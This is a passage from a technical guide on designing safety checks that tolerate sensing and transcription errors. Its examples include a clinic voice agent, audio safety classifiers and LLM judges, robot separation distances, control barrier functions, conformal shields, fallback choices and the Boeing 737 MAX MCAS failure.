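| "Please give me the digits one at a time" | The similar sounds of "six" and "sixteen" | The recogniser drops a digit |
| Keypad | Speech recognition | The caller presses a wrong key |
| Number shown on a screen | Unclear speech from the agent | The caller doesn't read it carefully |
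| Stored record | The current call's audio | The record is out of date or belongs to someone else |

None of these helps if the caller has miscounted the tablets. Some callers can't use a keypad or screen, and someone who may have taken an overdose could struggle with either, so if a caller doesn't respond, the system should transfer the call to a nurse.

A database match is strong evidence only if wrong values rarely match. Suppose a delivery company uses six-digit tracking numbers and 100,000 of the million possible numbers are active. If a misheard number is equally likely to be any of the others, it has about a one-in-ten chance of belonging to another customer. Also requiring the caller's phone number to match the one on the delivery record would remove most of these false matches. For the clinic, a prescription record could show the strength of the tablets, but not how many the caller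 took or whether they came from a different packet.

### Checks that examine the audio

A check can also get evidence from the recording itself, without involving the caller. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, April 2026) runs two checks in parallel. A sound detector examines the waveform for gunfire, sounds of distress, children's voices and the voices of about 6,000 public figures. A text check transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the words. Written rules then combine the two results, for instance by blocking sexual content in a child's voice.

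This design catches dangers that can't be detected from a transcript alone, but it doesn't necessarily provide two chances to catch the same danger. A rule that requires both a child's voice and sexual content fails if the system misses either one. If the system misses each in 5% of cases, independently, the rule misses nearly 10%. Redundancy requires two sources that can each detect the hazard alone, and a rule that acts when either does.

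For a check that has to work from transcripts, the most useful part of AudioGuard is probably the training of its text check. Kang and colleagues turned their written training examples into synthetic speech and back into text, so that the examples contained the kinds of mistakes a recogniser makes:

| Training text | Accuracy on the speech set | Accuracy on the ElevenLabs set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
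| Clean | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.917 |
| Passed through speech and a recogniser | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.948 |

Errors fell from 8.3% to 5.2%. The method needs no new labels, because each example keeps its original one. But synthetic speech leaves out most of what makes real calls difficult, so a clinic should add phone noise and recordings of its own callers. The training works best when other words in the sentence still indicate the danger, because it can't recover a "sixteen" that reached the model as "six".

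AudioGuard scored 0.832 on the benchmark's speech set, compared with 0.357 for Gemini 3. An answer counted as correct only if the system identified both the type of speaker (including the name of any celebrity) and the type of content. On the content alone, AudioGuard's text check scored 0.936 and Gemini 3 scored 0.934. AudioGuard's advantage therefore came from recognising voices, which is little help in applying a rule about tablet counts. Background noise lowered AudioGuard's combined score to 0.793.

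### Audio judges compared with transcript judges

In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (February 2026), Ivry and Watanabe tested whether models that receive audio judge safety better than models that read a transcript. They took 100 harmless synthetic conversations and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe one, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, to make 24,000 variants. Each judge gave every conversation a safety score from 0 to 1. *Sensitivity* here is the average drop in score for unsafe conversations at the severity level where that drop was smallest.

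With perfect transcripts, a text-only Llama model had a sensitivity of 0.457, compared with 0.280 for the best audio-capable model. With transcripts from the large version of Whisper, Llama's sensitivity fell to 0.282, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. A test on typed text would have missed this drop and made Llama look like the clear choice.

Ivry and Watanabe think the cause is that safety often depends on a few words, so a small number of errors can remove the evidence. However, the smaller Whisper model made almost three times as many errors and gave Llama nearly the same sensitivity (0.288). The number of wrong words therefore can't be the whole explanation. Errors were also unevenly spread over the types of harm:

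| Unsafe category | Word error rate, large Whisper | Word error rate, small Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| General or unspecified | 3.05% | 7.58% |
| Self-harm | 2.83% | 7.25% |
| Dangerous activities | 1.80% | 4.82% |
| Deception | 1.80% | 5.13% |
| Violence | 1.55% | 4.13% |
| Hate | 1.53% | 4.06% |
| Sexual content | 1.53% | 4.81% |
| Harassment | 1.51% | 4.42% |

Self-harm had nearly twice the error rate of violence or hate, which is bad news for a line that takes calls about overdoses.

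Adding audio to the transcript helped some models and not others. It barely changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity, though it improved the model's ranking of conversations by severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the five levels perfectly from true transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts it ordered only 40% of the pairs of levels correctly, and adding the audio raised this to 80%. These models are now old, and a test on clean synthetic speech can show little of the benefit of adding audio. A team should compare judges using the recogniser and the kind of recordings that the finished system will use.

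### Why two sources help less than hoped

Suppose the clinic adds an audio check to its transcript check and calls a nurse if either one detects a hazard. Each misses 5% of overdoses. If their misses are independent, both miss the same overdose in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, and a miss rate $m$ for each, the share that gets past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

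With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both checks miss is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%. That is a third of the original miss rate, but nearly seven times the 0.25% the clinic would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. Calling a nurse when either check flags a problem also produces the false alarms of both checks, with shared ones counted once.

The correlation between errors can be well above 0.3. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two written replies. Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation was 0.60 on a set of safety comparisons. Errors were about as correlated among models from one company as among models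 from several.

For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The errors of ten smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. A mixed panel of eleven got 91.5% of the comparisons right by majority vote, while the three leading models alone got 93.3%, so adding more independent sources doesn't help if they are wrong too often.

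In a voice system, the most obvious shared cause of failure is the microphone and the components directly after it. If the phone line cuts out, every later component loses the same word. Aircraft control software that depends on one sensor has a similar weakness, because it can't detect when that sensor fails. Mansoor and colleagues found that the way an app detected speech and dropped audio explained much of the difference in results on whispered speech. A second recogniser behind the same speech detector wouldn't receive the dropped audio either. The audio check built by Ranjan and colleagues doesn't use the transcript, but it takes its features from the same Whisper encoder that produces one, so sounds that the encoder represents poorly can cause errors in both.

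Recognisers from different companies can also share gaps in their training data. All eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested made some of the same errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found that systems from Amazon, Apple and Google all handled some vowels of under-represented speakers poorly, for example writing "cot" for "caught". *TRIDENT* (2025) proposes a redundant design for emergency calls in Caribbean accents. It cites an earlier test in which five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

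Newer software may not close these gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, and found that the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation to the next. Training on the callers' own kind of speech is more promising. According to *TRIDENT*, the large Whisper model had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, compared with 30% for a smaller one trained on Patois recordings. For a clinic with many Jamaican callers, a recogniser trained this way would probably be a better second source than another general-purpose product.

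The clinic should measure the overlap on real hazards before relying on it. An efficient way is to collect overdoses that the first check missed and run the second check on those. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second will miss about 5% of them, or 2 in 40. With a correlation of 0.3, it will miss about a third, or 13 in 40. Running both checks on 100 recorded overdoses isn't enough, because even with a correlation of 0.3 there is almost a one-in-five chance that both checks won't miss the same case.

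## How robots allow for sensing error in their safety limits

The clinic's agent can ask a caller to repeat a number, but a robot arm swinging towards someone can't wait for an answer. Robot engineers therefore allow for possible sensing error when they set the safety limit, so a robot with less accurate sensors has to slow down earlier or stay further away.

### The distance a robot arm must keep

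Factories use a *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of a robot. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that it filled a gap in ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, whose 2011 edition didn't cover robots that share space with people. ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the new edition of ISO 10218, which covers separation distance in a mandatory annex, Annex L. The formula below is from 2016, so a team working to the 2025 edition will need the exact terms from Annex L.

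*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
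| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| $S_p$ | Total | 1.21 m |

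Systems that don't measure how fast the person is moving use a default walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The intrusion allowance $C$ depends on the layout. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it to zero for an experiment in which nobody could enter the workspace undetected.

Delay matters more than the two position uncertainties, which make up only a tenth of the total. If the team switches to a detector that needs another 0.1 seconds per image, the person and the robot together cover another 0.26 metres before braking starts. That is more than twice the 0.12 metres for both uncertainties, so a slower but more accurate detector could force people to stay further away. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that, under the standards for safety-related control systems, the terms in the total must include worst-case computing times and allow for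 hardware faults.

Published examples can underestimate the separation distance a robot needs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation assumes that the arm reacts in 4 milliseconds, moves at 5 m/s, and stops in 100 milliseconds over 50 millimetres. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would raise the result to 0.44 metres. A team should measure its own robot's stopping distance with the load it will carry.

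Robots don't have to run at full speed until someone reaches the limit. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the boundaries of the two fields, the robot runs at a fraction of its normal speed when a person is at a distance $d$ between them:

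$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

With boundaries at 1.21 and 2.21 metres, a person 1.71 metres away halves the robot's speed, and a person at 1.21 metres stops it.

### A person the sensor misses

The term $Z_d$ covers measurement tolerance. For a laser scanner, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* lists causes of error such as low resolution and mistakes in aligning several scans. These errors shift the measured position of a detected person. If the sensor doesn't detect the person, there is no position to apply the tolerance to, so raising $Z_d$ from 0.10 metres to a full metre makes no difference.

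The team therefore needs a separate test for people the sensor misses. It can have people walk, crouch and reach into the cell many times, in the clothing and lighting of a normal shift, and count how often the sensor fails to respond. An average position error doesn't include these misses, just as confidence scores don't cover words that a recogniser dropped.

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it without having to recognise a person, which is an advantage over a camera with an object detector, but it also makes the robot slow down for vehicles and other robots. A factory can regain some of the lost time by letting the robot keep a shorter distance from machines than from people, but the limit then depends on a classifier. If the classifier labels a worker as a vehicle, the robot will keep too short a distance, even if it has measured the worker's position accurately.

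The new edition of ISO's standard does not cover places open to the public, or the hazards that arise when a robot moves around on a driverless truck or other mobile platform. The imagined warehouse robot that mistook a crouching worker for a box would need other rules.

### Control barrier functions

A moving robot can stop in time only if its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the obstacle. With a deceleration of $a$ and a distance of $d$, its speed must satisfy

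$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

A robot that can brake at 2 m/s² and has 5 metres of clear floor may travel at up to 4.5 m/s. If the measured distance could be as much as 1 metre too long, the limit must be based on 4 metres and falls to 4.0 m/s. The same error reduces the limit more at close range. At a measured distance of 2 metres, the limit falls from 2.8 to 2.0 m/s, and at 1 metre the robot may not move at all.

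*Control barrier functions* extend this idea to robots that can steer, tip over or fly. The engineer defines a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For the braking robot, $h$ is the distance left over after a full stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The safety filter then limits how fast this margin may shrink:

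$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. In the general form, $\alpha$ can be any suitable increasing function. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss also approaches zero, so a robot that starts with a positive margin never crosses the edge. This property is called *forward invariance*. At each moment, the filter selects the command closest to the planner's that meets the condition. If the planner's command already meets it, the filter leaves that command unchanged.

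Suppose the robot is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 4 m/s. Its braking distance is 4 metres, so $h$ is 1 metre. For this robot, the condition limits the acceleration $u$ to

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, that gives −1.5 m/s², so the robot has to brake at three-quarters of its full force. If the true distance could be only 4 metres, $h$ could be zero and the robot would have to brake at the full 2 m/s².

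This guarantee assumes that 2 m/s² is always available. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited commands and uncertain positions together. Its filter predicts where a prepared backup manoeuvre would take the robot from its estimated state, and requires a margin for possible error at every moment of that prediction.

Limited sensor range is a different problem from wrong readings. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) presents a filter that is off when obstacles are far away and switches on smoothly as the robot approaches one. The proof places no limit on the size of the commands, but real brakes are limited. If the warehouse robot can see only 5 metres ahead, its top speed is 4.5 m/s even when nothing is in view.

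### The measurement-robust condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how much stricter the condition must be when a camera or other sensor can give only an estimate $\hat x$ of the robot's state. A command $u$ is acceptable if

$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u - \epsilon\,(K_1 + K_2 + K_3 \lVert u \rVert) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

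Here $L_f h$ is how fast the margin changes if the robot receives no command, and $L_g h$ is how much a command changes that rate. The largest possible error in the estimate is $\epsilon$. The constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ limit how sharply $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ can change between nearby states. Multiplying them by $\epsilon$ gives the most the error could distort the calculation. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

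If only the braking robot's distance measurement can be wrong, $K_1$ and $K_3$ are zero, because $L_f h$ and $L_g h$ depend on speed alone. The robot then only has to reduce its margin by $\epsilon$, which is the same as assuming that the wall is 1 metre closer. If the speed measurement can also be wrong, $K_3$ matters and the required allowance increases with the size of the command, because the effect of a strong command is uncertain.

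If $\epsilon$ is large enough, there may be no command that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues explain that developers often add a slack variable so that the program can violate the condition, with a penalty, instead of finding no solution. The resulting controller may not enforce the safety limit. Anyone evaluating such a filter should check the code for a slack variable and find out how often the robot used it.

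Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. They first lowered every tilt reading by 0.2 (presumably radians, about 11 degrees). The Segway left its safe range with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter. They then replaced the tilt sensor with a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate tilt and position. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.2, the robust filter again kept the Segway safe and the ordinary one did not.

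Each comparison shows one run per filter, though, and the proof depends on numbers the researchers had to estimate. They estimated the constants from a grid of sample states, which can miss the steepest changes. In the camera test, the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, just over the assumed bound.

### Error bounds that change with the state

How much sensing error is safe depends on the robot's state. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error that the safety filter can tolerate in each state. This limit is large where the robot has plenty of margin, or where its commands strongly affect the margin. They suggest collecting more training images from states where the filter can tolerate the least error. If a perception team reports only its average error, the safety team can't tell whether the detector is accurate in those states.

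The actual error usually varies too. Suppose the warehouse robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 20% of the reading, and an engineer has simplified this to 1 metre everywhere. With the same brakes, the speed limits are:

| Measured distance | Limit with a fixed bound of 1 m | Limit with a bound of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.0 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 5 m | 4.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
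| 1 m | 0 | 1.8 m/s |

The fixed bound is too cautious at close range, where it prevents the robot from reaching a shelf. It is too lenient at 10 metres, because the true error there can be 2 metres.

Errors can also build up as a robot moves if it estimates its position by counting its own steps or wheel turns. In tests reported in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), a robot dog underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. The error could therefore reach 0.18 metres after 1 metre of travel and 0.72 metres after 4 metres. An error bound that was right at the start would soon be too small.

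### Filters that are too lenient or too cautious

Rober and colleagues divide recent error-robust filters into two groups. Some evaluate the safety condition at the robot's best estimate of its state and add an allowance for error, but they tend to let the robot collide when the error is large. Others look for a single command that is safe in every state the robot could be in, which can make the robot hesitate. For example, if the robot might be slightly left or slightly right of an obstacle's centre, neither steering left nor steering right is correct for both positions.

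Their own filter, DMR-CBF, is a compromise. It uses the worst case for how the margin would change without a command, and the best estimate for the effect of the command:

$$\min_{s} \left[ L_f h(s) + \alpha(h(s)) \right] + L_g h(\hat x)\,u \ge 0$$

The minimum is over all states $s$ that the robot could be in. The condition doesn't guarantee safety, because the effect of the command is calculated from the best estimate alone. The program can run a further test on the chosen command, and a command that passes is safe in every state the robot could be in. Rober and colleagues don't report how often commands passed. A second version, NMR-CBF, trains a neural network to predict the allowance. It is faster and less cautious, but has no such test.

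They simulated a small drone that had to fly past an obstacle while also keeping within limits on height and tilt. The position estimate could be wrong by up to 0.3 metres in each direction, and each filter controlled 1,000 flights:

| Filter | Allowance for error | Unsafe flights | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | None | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
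| R-CBF-QP | Added at the best estimate, adjusted during flight | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | Command must be safe in every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | Worst case for the drift, best estimate for the command | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | Learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

R-CBF-QP was perfect with a sensing error of 0.1 metres, but at the larger error it did hardly better than the filter that ignored the error. A team should therefore test a filter at the largest error it expects, not only at a typical one. Duality CBF was safe, and its caution slowed the drone only slightly here, with successful flights averaging 4.68 seconds compared with 4.56 for NMR-CBF. Its computing time of 45 milliseconds is a bigger obstacle for a drone that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds.

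The comparison leaves out Dean and colleagues' condition, which can be hard to satisfy when errors are large. It also favoured the error-robust filters by always keeping the simulated errors within a known bound, so the zeros don't show what happens when an engineer sets the bound too low.

In the tests, the robot dog had to walk past two obstacles. Its estimated position drifted naturally, and Rober and colleagues also shifted the estimate 15 centimetres to the right. The ordinary filter avoided a collision in 7 of 10 runs and NMR-CBF in all 10. Ten runs with each filter are too few to rule out chance, but the recorded paths support the explanation that errors in the estimate caused the collisions. In those runs, the estimate placed the dog on the wrong side of the first obstacle or well short of the second. Rober and colleagues had measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound for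 NMR-CBF to grow during each run so that it covered both the drift and the shift.

### Changing the observation or the action

All of these filters change the robot's commands. Another option is to change the controller's inputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated delivery drones whose satellite positioning had become unreliable, as happens between tall buildings or when someone interferes with the signal.

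Each drone followed a fixed route, received the broadcast positions of its neighbours, and could only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. A controller trained with accurate positions chose one of these actions every second. Two drones closer than 100 metres counted as a near mid-air collision. The simulation then shifted the reported positions by up to 60 metres along each axis, always in the direction that best hid the danger.

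Both filters first worked out the worst case consistent with the reported positions. For an assumed error of 42 metres, they moved each pair of drones up to 42 metres towards each other along each axis and increased their closing speed. The *action filter* let the controller decide from the original report, then used a barrier function to check whether that decision would be safe in the worst case one second later. If not, the filter replaced it with the nearest safe one. The *observation filter* gave the controller the worst case as if it were the real situation and used the resulting decision.

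The action filter made almost no difference to safety. The observation filter, with an assumed error of 42 metres, gave these results over 100 simulated episodes per row:

| Largest actual position error | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | Near-collisions per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
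| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Near-collisions fell by 90% when averaged over the error levels in the published table. With accurate positions, near-collisions rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. Counts that small could differ by chance, but Zongo and Wei attribute the rise to the filter's pessimism, and it also appeared when they assumed an error of 60 metres. When they assumed an error of only 6 metres, which was too low, the benefit had nearly disappeared once the real error reached 15 metres.

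Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the components' time horizons. The barrier function covers only one second ahead, while the controller has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. The action filter interrupted those sequences. When they gave more weight to closing speed in the barrier function, the action filter intervened in encounters that the controller would have resolved, and at the highest weight it performed worse than no filter. The observation filter performed about equally well at every weight.

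Observation filters aren't always the better choice, because they work only if the controller responds sensibly to danger, and they come with no proof. Zongo and Wei point out that a regulator who requires a proof might still prefer an action filter, because its condition holds regardless of how the controller behaves. But their simulation shows that such a proof can be of little practical use, since near-collisions continued even though the action filter nearly always had a permitted decision available. One likely reason is that the filter's prediction accounted for the drone's own change of speed but not for any change by its neighbour.

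The clinic's tablet rule is an action filter, since it lets the planner choose and then blocks the choice. An observation filter would instead give the planner the highest plausible count, "sixteen", and let it respond. That would help only if the planner treats sixteen tablets as an emergency, so the clinic would still want the rule.

### The conformal shield

A bound of 1 metre makes sense for a position but not for a label. A detector that confuses a worker with a box hasn't made a small error, and no margin around "box" contains "worker". For labels and other separate states, a safety filter can work with a set of possibilities instead. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build one from conformal prediction and a *shield*, a filter that removes actions judged too risky in the current state. It works in four steps:

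1. Assume for now that the agent always knows its true state. For every state and action, calculate the probability of failure within the next few moves if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.
2. Permit the action in that state if the probability is at most a chosen limit $\lambda$, such as 0.1.
3. While the agent runs, use conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of possible states, with a chosen coverage rate.
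4. Permit an action only if step 2 permits it in every state in the set.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing and the set contains two states, "on the centreline" and "slightly left of it". If the first permits all three steering commands and the second permits only straight and right, the shield permits straight and right. If the set instead contains "far left" and "far right", the first state permits only a right turn and the second only a left turn. No action is safe in both, so the agent is *stuck*.

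This method applies the worst-case rule from the clinic to actions, without requiring the developer to model how a camera image is produced. Earlier shields for agents with uncertain perception required such a model, which is nearly impossible to build for photographs of a taxiway.

### The taxiing test

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, giving 15 states. A simulated wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft and supplied 5,500 camera images. They used 60% of the images to train a neural network to recognise the states, and 15% for calibration. At each step the aircraft moved forward and the system chose straight, left or right, with a small chance that the aircraft would go a different way.

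The researchers recorded how often the network produced each set of states for each true state, instead of driving the robot. A program used those frequencies to calculate the probability that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 30 steps. For comparison, the researchers ran the same calculation for a shield that used only the network's single best estimate.

The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure, and a higher coverage rate lowered it further. But higher coverage also means larger sets, which have fewer actions in common, so the aircraft more often got stuck with no permitted action. It never got stuck with the single-estimate shield. The conformal shield completed more runs than the single-estimate shield at 95% coverage, but fewer at 99% and 99.5% because the aircraft got stuck in so many of them.

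The failure rate alone makes a shield look better than it is, because a run ends when the aircraft gets stuck and can't fail afterwards. A shield that permitted no actions would have a failure rate of zero. Developers should report failures, stuck cases and completed runs together.

The calculation also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent once the true state is known, but real errors often persist. If low sun hides the centreline in one image, it will probably hide it in the next few, and the aircraft could take several wrong steps in a row.

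Whether a system gets stuck depends partly on its available actions. The clinic's agent would never get stuck because it can always transfer the call, which is acceptable whether the number is six tablets or sixteen. All three of the simulated aircraft's actions moved it forward, so none was safe in every state. Scarbro and colleagues mention halting or alerting a person as possible responses but did not test them.

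### Testing the shield's guarantee

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run of $n$ steps, if every action meets the limit $\lambda$:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$$

With a limit of 0.1 per step, the bound on the probability of failure over 30 steps is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%. The real probability may be far lower, but a bound this high guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to 5% would require a limit of about 0.0017 per step, which would permit fewer actions.

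The proof also assumes perfect perception and an agent that never gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues make clear that it therefore applies to the shield from step 2, not to the conformal shield. They leave a bound for the complete system to future work.

Even with high coverage for each image, there can be a large chance of missing the true state at least once in a run. If 95% of sets contain the true state and the misses are independent, the chance that all 30 sets in a run contain it is only 21%. At 99% coverage it is 74%, and at 99.5% it is 86%. A missed state doesn't always lead to a dangerous action, but a developer would be badly wrong to read "95%" as the chance that the whole run is safe.

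The shield is meant to give only a local guarantee that, at the chosen rate, an action it permits meets the limit in the true state. Even this assumes that the agent will perceive everything correctly from the next step on. The guarantee would also hold only if the calibration images came from the same mixture of situations that the shielded aircraft meets. In the test, they came from a robot placed at random on the taxiway. An aircraft under the shield would probably spend most of its time near the centreline, and how it reached other states could affect its camera images there.

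Collecting new images from the shielded system would help, but recalibrating with them changes the sets. That changes which actions the shield permits, and so which situations the aircraft gets into. Scarbro and colleagues propose repeatedly running the system, collecting images and recalibrating, but they haven't yet shown that this leads to the guarantee.

Coverage can be good on average but poor in the most dangerous cases, such as the clinic's overdoses or, here, positions at the edge of the taxiway. With only 15 states, a developer can check each one separately. The 825 calibration images average 55 per state, which is enough to set a threshold for 95% coverage but not for 99%, because 99% requires at least 99 images of each state. For systems with continuous positions, Scarbro and colleagues point to work by Waite and others on conformal bounds that vary with the state, which can be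 tighter than a single bound for all states.

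## Choosing a fallback when the inputs cannot be trusted

A system's *fallback* is what it does when a check leaves it with no good choice. For example, the shield in the taxiing test could run out of actions that were safe in every possible state, and the clinic's agent may run out of questions before establishing how many tablets the caller took.

A fallback is an action, so it has hazards. A robot that stops can block a fire exit, and an agent that hangs up on unclear callers will eventually hang up on someone reporting an emergency. A fallback also has inputs. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera becomes unreliable and its fallback is to drive to the nearest parking bay. If the robot uses the same camera to find the bay, the fallback will probably fail too. Stopping where it is avoids this problem because it requires little more than working brakes.

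The developer should trace the fallback's inputs to their sources, as with the check's inputs, and exclude any that depend on the component in doubt. If the fallback can't work with the remaining inputs, the system needs a simpler fallback.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What it needs to know | How long it takes | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | That the brakes work and this is a safe place to stand | 2 seconds for a robot at 4 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² | In fast traffic, at an emergency exit, in the air |
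| Slow down | How far the sensors still work reliably | Begins at once and builds up as the speed falls | When the hazard is already close |
| Hold the last safe state | The age of the last good reading, and how fast things can change | None | When it lasts too long, or the last reading was already wrong |
| Hand over to a person | That someone is available, alert and informed | Seconds in a vehicle, perhaps minutes in a phone queue | When the hazard arrives before the person understands it |
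| Continue with fewer powers | Which actions are harmless under every plausible reading | None | When inaction causes harm |

Slowing down helps because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. A robot that drops from 4 to 2 m/s needs 1 metre to stop instead of 4.

A held reading needs an expiry time. Suppose the last good reading put a worker 3 metres outside the robot's protective distance. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the worker could cover that in 1.9 seconds, so the reading must expire sooner. A developer can use several fallbacks in sequence, for example holding the reading for half a second, then slowing the robot, then stopping it. Each step should need less information than the one before.

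### Fallbacks for language agents

A text agent can usually pause in the middle of a task without much harm, which gives it options that a moving car lacks. One is to allow only reversible actions. An agent with a doubtful tracking number could be allowed to look up a delivery but not redirect it. Even if a tool can undo an action, a mistake is reversible only if someone notices it early enough to undo its consequences. The clinic can cancel an appointment with one command, but if a caller who took sixteen tablets hangs up reassured, cancelling won't recover the lost time.

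Another option is to delay the action. Suppose a delivery company waits an hour before it applies a change of address and texts the new address to the customer during that time. If 60% of customers read the message in time and 90% of those notice a mistake, the delay prevents 54% of wrong changes. Without the message, the delay would prevent hardly any, because no new evidence would arrive during the hour. Delay is a poor fallback for a possible overdose, because waiting can itself cause harm.

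To transfer a caller to a person, the clinic needs someone free to take the call and a note that includes the doubtful readings. It also needs a plan for when every nurse is busy, such as playing a recorded message that tells anyone who has taken more than 8 tablets to get urgent help. The message doesn't depend on a transcript, so a recognition error can't change it, but the caller still has to hear it and act on it.

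### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which Albright (2019) says made it unstable in some rare flight conditions. Boeing countered this with MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air is too large. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading for this angle that was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed the following March, killing all 157 on board.

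Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors in Indonesia's final report on the crash. The aircraft, a 737 MAX, had two flight control computers that took turns controlling pitch, according to the aviation website Code7700. Each had access to the other's information, but the design did not allow it to use it.

A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is enough reason to switch MCAS off and tell the pilots. MCAS was meant for rare conditions, so doing nothing would usually have been much safer than pushing the nose down on a false reading.

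MCAS relied on the pilots as its fallback. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed American guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew had also never learned how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, according to Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). A team that relies on a human response should measure it in a simulator, with the alarms and repeated failures that would accompany a real fault.

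Boeing's fixes included changing how the sensors supply information to the cockpit and improving crew manuals and pilot training (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

### Tempe, 2018

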